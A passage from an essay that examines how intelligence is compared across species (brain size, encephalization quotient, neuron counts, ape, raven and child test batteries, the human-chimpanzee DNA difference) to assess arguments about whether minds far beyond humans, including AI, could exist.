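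It is also very strict, since squirrels' memory for acorns alone would keep humans from counting as beyond squirrels. But such an exception may not matter much. If C scored only 4 on test 3, it would still have 21 points to the others' 16. If tests 1 and 2 counted equally, test 3 would have to count more than six times as much as either to put A or B ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares have roughly this situation in mind in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, when they argue that a machine could far surpass us without any single number to measure the gap. Their argument doesn't require a machine that is better at everything either, though it does require a view about which abilities matter most. If the gap is wide enough, however, people with quite different views will agree on who is ahead. So even if Kelly is right that no machine will ever do everything better than we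 do, a machine could still outclass us at nearly everything we care about.

Tyson's aliens would presumably be like mind C. If they beat us at every task on a long and varied list, it would be strange to deny that they were more capable than us. But mind C's scores might all come from speed and memory. Deutsch could then accept the whole table and still say that we could understand anything mind C did.

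## How intelligence is compared between species

Tyson asks us to imagine aliens as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, so it would help to know how far that is. Biologists have tried to find out by measuring brains and by giving different species the same tests.

### Brains and bodies

Brain weight alone doesn't give a sensible ranking of species by intelligence. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, but elephants and sperm whales have much larger brains than ours, some weighing over 8 kilograms (Cairó, *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, 2017). Dividing brain weight by body weight doesn't give a sensible ranking either. The brain makes up about 2 percent of a human's weight and 2.7 percent of a marmoset's (BuzzFeed News, *Does (Brain) Size Matter?*, 2015), yet marmosets are not considered especially bright, even among monkeys.

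In the late 1960s Harry Jerison proposed comparing an animal's brain with the brain that a typical mammal of its weight would have. Larger mammals have larger brains, but brain weight rises more slowly than body weight. Jerison used body weight to the power of two-thirds, which means that an animal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain four times as heavy. His measure is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, with both weights in grams:

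EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight<sup>2/3</sup>)

A typical mammal weighing 65 kilograms would have a brain of about 194 grams. A person of that weight has a brain of 1,350 grams, so the EQ, the ratio of actual to expected brain weight, is about 7. A typical mammal of 45 kilograms would have a brain of about 152 grams, and a chimpanzee of that weight has one of 400 grams, for an EQ of about 2.6. The average mammal has an EQ of 1, and Cairó gives 0.68 for the tiger.

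EQ is a ratio scale, so "1 percent more EQ" has a definite meaning. But EQ measures brain weight relative to body size, which can change while intelligence stays the same. If our 65-kilogram person gained 25 kilograms, their EQ would fall from 7 to about 5.6. A species' EQ can change in a similar way. *Why big brains?* notes that EQ may partly reflect recent changes in body size, and that carnivores' brain size seems to have lagged behind their body size as they evolved.

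Gorillas score low on this measure. A 120-kilogram gorilla with a 500-gram brain has an EQ of about 1.7, while a 7-kilogram rhesus monkey with a 90-gram brain has about 2.1. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* describes a similar mismatch between gorillas and capuchin monkeys.

Robert Deaner and his colleagues compared several brain measurements with how well different primates had done in laboratory tests. They stated their finding in the title of their 2007 paper, *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability*. Other primate studies consistently favor either absolute brain size or the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, according to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*.

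Deaner still thought body size mattered. He said in a news item from Grand Valley State University that larger bodies probably need some extra brain to handle the "neural traffic". Otherwise it would be puzzling that men generally have larger brains than women but no consistent sex differences in IQ exist, or that whales have larger brains than people.

van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021), in *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, used differences between the sexes to work out how large the correction should be. In some primate species, males are much heavier than females. If the two sexes are equally capable, the difference between their brains shows how much brain the extra body needs. The preprint, *A farewell to EQ*, puts the exponent at about 0.27 instead of two-thirds and recommends that researchers stop using EQ.

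The exponent makes a large difference. The table compares three pairs of animals, using round figures for their weights. A number above 1 means the first animal of the pair scores higher.

| Exponent for body weight | Human / chimpanzee | Gorilla / rhesus monkey | Human / elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (brain weight alone) | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.27 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 2/3 (EQ) | 2.6 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
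| 1 (share of body weight) | 2.3 | 0.3 | 22 |

No row puts all three pairs in the order most people expect, although the 0.27 value comes from primates and may not apply to elephants. An exponent of one-half would produce that order, but if we chose it for that reason, brain size would no longer be independent evidence of which animals are more intelligent.

The choice of how to correct for body size has also affected theories of evolution. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000), in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition*, observed that early studies supported the idea that primates became intelligent to find food, while later studies, which corrected for body size differently, pointed to the demands of social life. According to *Whatever you want*, body size alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size among primates, which leaves less than 10 percent for these theories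 to explain.

### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count brain cells by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. An African elephant's has about three times as many, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. In the cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception and planning, an elephant has about 6 billion neurons and a human has about 16 billion.

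This explains how a larger brain could be less capable than ours. It also helps explain why some birds are clever, since the brains of parrots and songbirds contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size.

Whales are harder to explain. In 2014 researchers estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has more neurons in its neocortex than any other mammal examined so far, including humans. Perhaps pilot whales are more intelligent than we realize. If we reject that possibility because it seems absurd, we are again judging neuron count by a ranking we already believed.

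Even among humans, who can all take the same tests, brain size is a weak predictor of intelligence. Cairó cites an analysis of 88 studies in which the correlation between brain volume and intelligence was about 0.24, so differences in volume account for roughly 6 percent of the variation in intelligence.

### Apes and toddlers

Tyson says the smartest chimpanzees can do what human toddlers do. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested something close to this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The tasks took each participant three to five hours over several days.

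Ten of the tasks were about the physical world: space, quantities and causes. The other six were social, and involved learning from people, communicating with them and working out what they were looking at or trying to do. In many tasks, the experimenter hid a reward and the participant had to choose where it was. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct responses:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
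|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a hidden reward as it changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Using sound to find a reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Pointing to the cup that hides a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what a person is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
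| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

Ordinary chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical tasks, so Tyson didn't need to restrict his claim to the smartest ones. But they did about half as well on the social tasks, so no single mental age describes a chimpanzee. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, which should have put the children equally far ahead on both kinds of task.

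One task accounts for much of the social gap. The social score averages three categories, one of which consists only of copying a demonstrated solution, which each participant tried three times. Without that category, the children's lead over the chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, so how the two species rank depends on the kind of task.

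By 2020 researchers had given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 long-tailed macaques and olive baboons. Surprisingly, the monkeys did about as well as the apes, even though a chimpanzee's brain is several times as heavy as a macaque's. Either the extra brain tissue adds little to the abilities the battery tests, or the battery misses most of what the tissue adds.

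### Ravens with 15-gram brains

A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, less than a twentieth of a chimpanzee's. For *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which answered by pointing or pecking with their beaks. They tested the birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, though one dropped out in the second round. The ravens did about as well at four months as at sixteen.

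Pika and colleagues then compared the ravens with the apes from the 2007 study. The ravens were about as good as the apes at handling quantities and working out what a person was trying to do. They were slightly worse at communicating and understanding causes, and clearly worse at spatial tasks.

Eight birds from four families are a small sample, and the evidence that the ravens' strengths differed from the apes' is borderline. If the species had the same pattern of strengths, results at least this uneven would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The paper calls the result significant, although the usual cutoff is 5 percent.

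The ravens' poor performance at finding hidden food is also strange, because ravens hide food in many places and go back for it. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have treated the experimenter as a competitor, in which case the test would have measured how they deal with rivals as well as how they keep track of food.

### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014) covered many more species but used only two tasks. They tested 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, the animal found food in the same place several times and then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. It failed if it searched in the old place. In the other task, the animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get the food inside. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the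 wall.

Absolute brain volume predicted performance better than anything else the team examined. But birds did not fit this pattern when other researchers tested more of them. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi and colleagues found that some birds did as well as great apes. Chappell (2016) explains in *Bird brains* that bird species with larger brains did better than other birds, yet birds matched primates with far larger brains. So brain size may help rank birds against each other but not against primates.

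*Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that in the task where the food moved, only monkeys and apes did better than the 33 percent expected from guessing among three cups. Brain size predicted performance within that group but not among other mammals. This task's data included only three bird species, however, so the result is weak evidence about birds as a whole.

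The tasks also require less than the term "self-control" suggests. An animal only has to stop itself from making an unhelpful movement, whereas a stronger form of self-control involves giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, which is one reason for the question in the title *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of MacLean's project but denies that it provides insight into how self-control evolved.

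### The chimpanzee who beat the students

Chimpanzees can also beat adult humans at some tasks. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared in different places on a touchscreen, and then white squares covered them. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When he could see the numerals for only about a fifth of a second, he was right about 80 percent of the time. University students were right about 40 percent of the time on the same test.

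But Ayumu had practiced far more than the students. Other researchers later gave extensive practice to a few people, who then matched his accuracy. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a comparison has to account for how much practice each of them needed, which a final score doesn't measure.

Even if chimpanzees remember glimpsed numerals better than humans do, this would be one more exception, like the squirrels' memory for acorns. It would be strange to conclude that Ayumu was more intelligent than the students.

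### A general factor in animals

Species would be easier to put on one scale if animals had something like the human general factor. Such a factor could appear among individuals of one species, as it does in humans, or in comparisons between species, and either pattern could exist without the other. For example, crows as a group might be better than pigeons at both remembering and using tools, even if the crows with the best memories were no better with tools than other crows.

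Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, argue for a general factor of cognitive ability across primate species. They add that researchers have reported one in rodents, rabbits, raccoons, cats, dogs, ravens and pigeons.

Pika and colleagues describe a later analysis of the chimpanzees' and children's scores on the ape battery, which found a distinct spatial ability but not separate physical and social ones. In 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence for general intelligence in animals. Some of the commentaries published with their article questioned whether a statistical factor in animals' scores reflects a general ability.

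A calm, hungry animal that is used to people will probably do better on every test than a frightened or well-fed one. That could produce a general factor even if the animals' mental abilities were unrelated. Herrmann and colleagues found a hint of this in apes, since the bolder ones did better on the physical tasks, though not on the social ones. Comparisons between species would likewise favor those that adjust easily to captivity.

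### Are all other vertebrates equally intelligent?

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail drew on such problems to propose that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, in either degree or kind. He made an exception for humans, because of language. If a goldfish fails a task that a monkey passes, the goldfish may have been less motivated, failed to notice the signal or been unable to make the right movement. Macphail argued that nobody had ruled out all such explanations for any supposed difference in intelligence.

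If he was right, Urban's staircase has only two steps, and chimpanzees share the lower one with goldfish. We would then have no long series of steps below us from which to infer more above.

His suspicions about the tests were often reasonable. Rats learn some problems slowly when they have to tell objects apart by sight, but they learn similar problems quickly when the objects differ in smell. Someone who used only the visual version would underestimate the rats' ability to learn.

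Rearing can also matter. When another team gave Herrmann's battery to four species of parrots, the birds performed at chance level in every category, although parrots have done impressive things in other experiments. Pika and colleagues point out that the people who tested their ravens had raised them by hand. The parrots were tested by people who had not raised them, some of whom were strangers to the birds.

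People also design most tests and take part in many of them. Young ravens follow the gaze of other ravens from about eight weeks old, but don't follow a human's until seven weeks later. Anyone who tested an eleven-week-old raven with a human experimenter would wrongly conclude that it couldn't follow a gaze. In the ape battery, the children and the apes both watched a human, so only the children watched a member of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the animals watched a human or one of their own kind.

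Some tests require less cooperation. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked in advance at the place where someone would mistakenly search for an object, although they knew the object was gone. This suggests that chimpanzees have at least an implicit grasp of false beliefs, which many researchers had thought was unique to humans. A chimpanzee that fails a test in which it has to choose a cup might pass one in which the experimenter only tracks its eyes.

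Humans and apes are hard to compare fairly even before testing starts. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that human babies learn to attend closely to other people because they can't move around much in their first year. Young chimpanzees can explore on their own. If the hypothesis is correct, some of the children's advantage in social learning may come from their early experience. Children from one German city also can't represent all humans, since many mental skills vary between societies, as *Understanding others' preferences* emphasizes.

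These reasons for caution don't justify believing that a goldfish and a chimpanzee are equally intelligent. Someone can always suggest another explanation for an animal's failure, just as Deutsch can always say that a person who failed to learn something didn't really want to. But these explanations become less convincing if the animal keeps failing after experimenters have changed the signals, the rewards and the movements it has to make.

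Results on other tasks can also rule out some explanations. The chimpanzees in Herrmann's study were as good as the children at pointing out the right cup to a person, so a general unwillingness to cooperate with humans can't easily explain why the chimpanzees did so much worse at copying a solution.

### An order without a unit

Test scores can't go below zero, but that doesn't put them on a ratio scale, because an animal that knows nothing can still score well above zero by guessing. In the task where participants used sound to find a reward, the children were right 85 percent of the time and the chimpanzees 61 percent, a ratio of about 1.4. Because there were two cups, guessing alone would give 50 percent. Measured from that baseline, the children scored 35 points and the chimpanzees 11, a ratio of about 3.2. Easier or harder questions would change both ratios.

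Brain measures have proper units, either weight or number of cells, but nobody knows how to convert them into intelligence. A simple conversion could go badly wrong, as in the case of the pilot whale.

Some pairs of species are easier to rank than others. Almost any broad set of tests would put adult humans ahead of chimpanzees, because humans can do so many things that no chimpanzee can. The ranking of chimpanzees and dogs, or of ravens and macaques, depends much more on which tests are used.

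## What separates humans from chimpanzees, and what the "one percent" measures

Tyson's 1 percent is a real measurement of DNA. Biologists arrived at it half a century ago, before anyone could read a genome, and the two who made it famous thought it was a poor guide to how the species differ.

### Where the figure came from

Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson, of the University of California, Berkeley, had to compare humans and chimpanzees indirectly. In one method, electrophoresis, an electric field pulls proteins through a gel, and two versions of a protein with different charges travel at different speeds. In another, DNA hybridization, researchers mix single strands of DNA from both species, let them pair up and then heat them. The strands separate at a temperature roughly 1 degree Celsius lower for each 1 percent of mismatch.

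Pray says in *Evolutionists Present Their 1.3% Solution* that every method gave about the same result. The genetic distance between humans and chimpanzees was too small to account for their differences in anatomy and behavior. In Jon Cohen's 2007 Science article *The Myth of 1%*, King said that a difference of only 1 percent had been "heretical" at the time.

King and Wilson (1975) proposed in *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* that the major differences between the two species come from gene regulation. A gene contains the instructions for a protein, and other stretches of DNA control when and where cells make it, and how much. The same proteins can build a larger brain if the cells that produce neurons divide for longer.

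They also had evidence that genetic distance doesn't measure how different two animals are in other ways. As Carr (2010) summarizes it in *Contrasting patterns of Organismal versus Molecular Evolution*, humans and chimpanzees are genetically closer to each other than some identical-looking species of fruit fly are. Human and chimpanzee genes have also changed by about the same amount since the two lineages separated, although humans have changed far more in other ways.

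### It depends what you count

The human and chimpanzee genomes are each a sequence of about three billion DNA letters, of four kinds. In 2005, the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium published a draft genome of Clint, a captive male chimpanzee, in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*. The consortium compared about 2.4 billion letters of it with the human genome and found that 1.23 percent differed. Some of those differences are variation within each species. The consortium estimated that the fixed differences, which separate humans in general from chimpanzees in general, are 1.06 percent or less.

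So "about 1 percent" is correct for that count, but other counts give very different results:

| What is counted | Difference between humans and chimpanzees |
|---|---|
| Single letters, where the genomes line up | 1.2 percent |
| The same, plus every inserted or deleted letter | about 4 percent |
| Copies of genes | 6.4 percent |
| Links between genes that are active together in the cortex | 17.4 percent found only in humans |
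| Proteins that are not identical | 71 percent |

The first two rows differ because of how people compare texts of different lengths. Suppose one text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and another reads "the cat sat quietly on the mat". If you compare them position by position, nearly everything after "sat" looks different. It makes more sense to line up the words they share and count "quietly" separately, either as one change or as seven letters.

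The consortium found about 35 million single-letter changes and about 5 million insertions and deletions, but the insertions and deletions covered some 90 million letters. Varki and Altheide, in *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, include all those letters and get a difference of about 4 percent. Counting each insertion or deletion once, regardless of length, would give about 1.4 percent. The blog Sandwalk (2025) argues that counting every letter is deceptive if you want to know how many mutations have occurred, since one mutation can insert a thousand letters.

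The geneticist Roy Britten told BioWorld that counting missing pieces of DNA had reduced the match between humans and chimpanzees to 95 percent. *MUMmer4* (Marçais, Delcher and colleagues, 2018) gives two figures instead of one, reporting that the genomes are 98 percent identical across 96 percent of their length.

None of these methods measures how important a change is, since one changed letter can disable a gene while a thousand extra letters may have no effect. The typical protein differs by only two of its building blocks, one changed in each lineage, so the 71 percent in the last row is less dramatic than it sounds.

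The figure for gene copies comes from a 2006 study by Matthew Hahn's team, which Cohen describes. The team estimated that the human lineage had gained 689 genes and the chimpanzee lineage had lost 729. The total, 1,418, is 6.4 percent of about 22,000 genes.

### The parts that don't line up

In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced six ape species almost completely, including repetitive stretches that earlier projects had left out. They predicted just over 1,000 gene gains, duplications and losses between humans and other apes, which is 4 or 5 percent of the total. They also found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome either failed to align with another species' genome or had no simple one-to-one match. The highest figures came from comparing humans with gorillas.

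This should not be added to the 1 percent as evidence that chimpanzees are much less like us than biologists had thought. Many of these stretches repeat the same sequence many times. If one genome has 300 copies and another has 450, nobody can tell which copies correspond, so there are no pairs of letters to compare. Yoo and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to the technical limits of alignment in such regions.

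The number of copies also varies within a species. Among ten human genomes, one repeated group of genes on chromosome 14 ranged from 22 to 260 copies. Even the two sets of chromosomes in a single gorilla, one from each parent, failed to align over about 14 percent of their length, which is not evidence that the parents had very different minds.

Estimates of how many single DNA letters differ have hardly changed. *Evolutionary dynamics of pseudoautosomal region 1 in humans and great apes* (Bergman and Schierup, 2022) gives a difference of 1.37 percent between humans and chimpanzees, excluding the sex chromosomes. The geneticist Svante Pääbo told *Science*, "I don't think there's any way to calculate a number" that combines all the differences.

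### Equally far from orangutans

Any such number would still be a poor measure of ability. Bergman and Schierup put the difference between humans and orangutans at 3.4 percent. Chimpanzees are about as genetically distant from orangutans as we are, because the ancestors of orangutans branched off 18 to 20 million years ago, long before the human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 6 million years ago.

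Humans and chimpanzees are almost equally distant from orangutans genetically. For the ends of the chromosomes, where DNA changes faster, adding up Bergman and Schierup's estimates for each branch of the family tree gives 4.39 percent between humans and orangutans and 4.38 percent between chimpanzees and orangutans.

DNA distance did not match the differences in ability on the social tasks that Herrmann and colleagues set. Chimpanzees are genetically closer to humans than to orangutans, but they scored 38 percentage points below the children and only 3 above the orangutans. On the physical tasks, chimpanzees' scores were closer to the children's than to the orangutans', as their DNA would suggest.

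Most of the changes in our DNA probably have nothing to do with intelligence. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) think only a small fraction of the tens of millions of mutations is likely to contribute much to specifically human traits. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*, they searched for the regions that changed fastest after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. A stretch of 500 letters qualified if it had at least 29 changes, where three or four would be typical.

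They found 1,596 such regions, covering 0.05 percent of the genome. Tests in cells showed that some of them can increase the activity of genes in the developing brain. But the same method found 2,517 fast-changing regions in chimpanzees and 2,403 in bonobos, so rapid change in DNA is not unique to humans. Some of it occurs because mutations are frequent in those places.

### One percent of what?

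If Tyson's aliens were 1 percent beyond us on an IQ test, they would score 101 to the average person's 100. That one point moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Many people's scores change by more than one point when they retake the test.

Even this result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If test makers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, a 1 percent increase would be five points and would move an average person only to the 52nd percentile.

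Brain weight at least has a true zero, so a percentage difference in it is meaningful. One percent of a 1,350-gram brain is 13.5 grams, while the brains of healthy adults often differ by more than 100 grams. If the standard deviation of brain weight is about 130 grams, the weak correlation between brain volume and intelligence implies that people with an extra 13.5 grams would score about 0.4 IQ points higher on average. A chimpanzee's brain would have to grow by almost 240 percent to weigh as much as ours.

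The remaining possibility is that the "one percent" refers to DNA. Our lineage has changed about 0.7 percent of its DNA letters in the 6 million years since it separated from the chimpanzees', so at the same rate a further 1 percent would take nearly 9 million years. The result would not necessarily be more intelligent. The chimpanzee lineage has also changed by about 0.7 percent, without developing human-level intelligence. Tyson's aliens are supposed to be further along in the same direction as us, but a percentage of DNA measures only the amount of change.

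His argument is more interesting if "1 percent" just stands for whatever turned an ape into a human, but then we would have to know what that was.

### Brains, genes and speech

The most obvious change is in brain size. Australopithecines, relatives of our ancestors who lived around three million years ago, had brains of about 450 cubic centimeters, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Ours are about three times as large. But size can't be the whole explanation. Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours, and *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia, had a brain of only about 420 cubic centimeters, yet archaeologists found stone tools in the cave where it lived.

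Some of the genetic changes fit King and Wilson's proposal, and others involve new genes. Yoo and colleagues identify several human-only genes that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. One of them, *NOTCH2NL*, seems to delay the point at which certain cells stop multiplying and turn into neurons. It arose through duplication, so it doesn't show up in a count of single-letter differences between matching stretches of DNA.

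Humans and macaques both have the gene *ADCYAP1*, but it is regulated differently in humans and is less active in certain neurons of the motor cortex. In songbirds, it is also less active in the neurons that produce learned songs. This suggests that one step toward speech was a change in how active an old gene was in the brain, though one gene is a small part of the explanation.

Other apes have some of the ingredients of language. In *Extensive compositionality in bonobos* (2025), Mélissa Berthet and colleagues analyzed the situations in which wild bonobos made particular calls and call combinations. In some combinations, one call seemed to modify the meaning of the other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer", which means someone who dances badly, not a bad person who dances. Until then, many researchers had thought that only humans combined meanings in this way. But the bonobos' combinations were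 short, and nobody has shown that bonobos can keep extending them to describe new things, as people do with sentences.

### Darwin's mistake?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind." Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in their 2008 article *Darwin's Mistake*. They accept that animals notice relations between things, such as one stone being larger than another, but argue that only humans can compare relations with other relations, or reason about unseen causes and mental states. They think this one difference helps explain why only humans have language, algebra and religion.

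One test of the idea is called relational matching. An animal sees a pair of circles, then chooses between a pair of squares and a pair made up of a triangle and a star. The squares are the correct choice because they are the same as each other, as the circles are. Neither option contains a circle, so the animal seems to need the relation "same" to choose correctly.

Penn and his co-authors suggest that the animal could use an easier method, responding to how much variety it sees, since a pair of circles and a pair of squares both have none. Baboons and pigeons did well when the displays contained 16 pictures but worse with fewer. That makes sense if they were judging variety, which is harder to notice in a small display.

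The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. In their reply, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie emphasized the role of language. Chimpanzees that had learned symbols for "same" and "different" had done better at relational matching than chimpanzees that had not. Perhaps the difference between untrained human and chimpanzee minds is fairly modest, and symbols make it much larger. After all, children spend years learning words for relations, and four-year-olds often fail the test with pairs.

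Later experiments made it harder to separate humans from other animals with this test. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported in 2011 that six of 29 baboons had learned the version with pairs after thousands of trials. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two crows that had learned to match items by color, shape or number then passed without any training in matching relations. Neither result rules out the explanation based on variety, because two identical shapes have less variety than two different ones. So passing the test can't prove that an animal compares relations as people do.

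For *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues hid food in one of two boxes and gave chimpanzees clues about where it was. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. Chimpanzees that had chosen a box on weak evidence tended to switch when they got strong evidence for the other. Those that got strong evidence first tended to keep their choice.

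A simple rule, such as trusting sight over sound, could explain that much. But the researchers also undermined some of the clues, for example by revealing that a stone had made the rattling noise or that what looked like food was only a picture. The chimpanzees took this into account, which suggests that they kept track of why they had believed the food was in a particular box. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that apes have no grasp at all of relations between relations.

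In 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye published an experiment on pretending with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one of them. Asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice 68 percent of the time, when chance would have given 50. When offered real or pretend juice, he usually chose the real juice, so he does not seem to have confused the two. Kanzi is a single, very unusual ape, and if Gentner and Christie are right about symbols, his performance may depend on his symbol training and may not be typical of bonobos without it.

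Penn and his colleagues are probably wrong if they mean that other animals have none of the relevant ability, but they may still be right that humans can do things with it that no other animal can do at all. Comparing two pairs means keeping four items in mind. A creature that could hold only three would fail every time, but might succeed if it could hold one more. A difference of degree in memory could therefore produce a difference of kind in ability. Nobody has shown that this happened to our ancestors, but the possibility means that finding the beginnings of the ability in apes doesn't rule out a large gap between what they and humans can do.

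### Knowledge that accumulates

Humans also differ from chimpanzees in having cumulative culture, knowledge that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested for its beginnings with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. Eight groups of three- and four-year-old children had two and a half hours, and in five groups at least two children reached it. The children showed each other what to do, copied each other and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees mostly worked for themselves.

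Chimpanzees can learn things from each other that they don't work out alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees in Zambia a machine that released peanuts if they pulled out a drawer, held it open and put a ball in. None solved it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it. Cumulative culture requires this kind of learning, but it also requires improving a skill and passing on the improved version.

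Some of the gap is due to culture. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills had human brains but lacked the knowledge needed to live in the Australian interior. They starved to death there in 1861, in a region where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The Yandruwandha ate a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it too, apparently without preparing it the same way, and grew weaker. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him.

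Magnus Vinding argues that culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. His argument is persuasive for achievements such as the Hubble telescope, which no single brain could have produced.

But chimpanzees don't acquire human culture even when people raise them like children. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, Donald, treating the two as similarly as they could. Gua was ahead in some respects at first, but she never learned to speak. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, by which time Donald had begun to imitate her food calls. So something about individual brains must explain why human children absorb so much of what the people around them know, while culture explains how that difference led to cities and telescopes.

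### Could the step happen again?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the evolution of our ancestors' brains as an investment, and concludes that the returns on improving a mind had not begun to diminish sharply by the time evolution reached us. Brains use a lot of energy, so larger or better ones spread only if they help their owners leave more descendants. In our lineage they grew over millions of years, which suggests that improvements continued to be worth the energy they used. The gains in ability also did not require vastly greater investment each time, since a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky expects that the returns on improving AI will not diminish sharply either.

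The conclusion is reasonable for the range between apes and humans, but natural selection favors traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they improve understanding. If people compete with one another for food, allies and mates, being slightly cleverer than the neighbors can be a large advantage even when it adds little to what anyone understands. Culture also changes the benefit, since a better memory is more useful to someone with a language and a toolkit to learn than to an ape with neither. The growth of our ancestors' brains may therefore show how valuable it became to learn from others, rather than how much a better brain could discover unaided.

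The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reply in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which argues against the idea that AI will suddenly jump from being nearly useless to being enormously powerful, as apes seemed to do when they became human. He says that chimpanzees evolved to do things such as finding fruit and managing their rivals, and that our advantage over them at those tasks is much smaller than at science or technology. Because selection had neglected the abilities that civilization depends on, a few fairly simple changes could improve them enormously. AI developers deliberately work on making their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements gradually.

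If he is right, we can't assume the next change of similar size would have a similar effect. Someone who has never juggled may improve more in a week than a professional does in a year, because the beginner still has all the easy gains to make.

But Christiano's argument also gives Tyson some support. If Pinker is right about what our ancestors needed, natural selection didn't favor scientific ability in humans either, so fairly simple changes to the human brain might still make it much better at science. Christiano's argument is a reason to doubt that a system people are deliberately improving would make a sudden jump, but not a reason to doubt that minds much more intelligent than ours could exist.

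Vinding's argument is a bigger problem for the idea that the same step could be repeated. A species can go from having almost no cumulative culture to having it only once. Tyson's aliens might have a better version, with larger populations, better memories and faster ways of sharing what they know, but we already have cumulative culture. To be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, they would need something that improves on language as much as language improves on an ape's calls. Nobody has described such a thing, but no ape could have described language either, so this is only weak evidence against it.

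## How much room there is above the human level

Nobody can describe the next step above human intelligence, but there might still be a reason it can't happen. Natural selection could stop making minds more intelligent once they reach our level, or brains could run into physical limits. Tasks could also leave so little room for improvement that a far more intelligent mind would barely outperform us.

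### Does selection stop at our level?

The writer James Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that natural intelligence stops at two ceilings. The first comes from living in groups. Clever animals are better at cheating one another, and small groups give them fewer chances to cheat. Baboon groups usually have no more than a couple of hundred members, and chimpanzee groups rarely have more than a hundred. Writing, scholarship and advanced thought need a division of labor among many more individuals.

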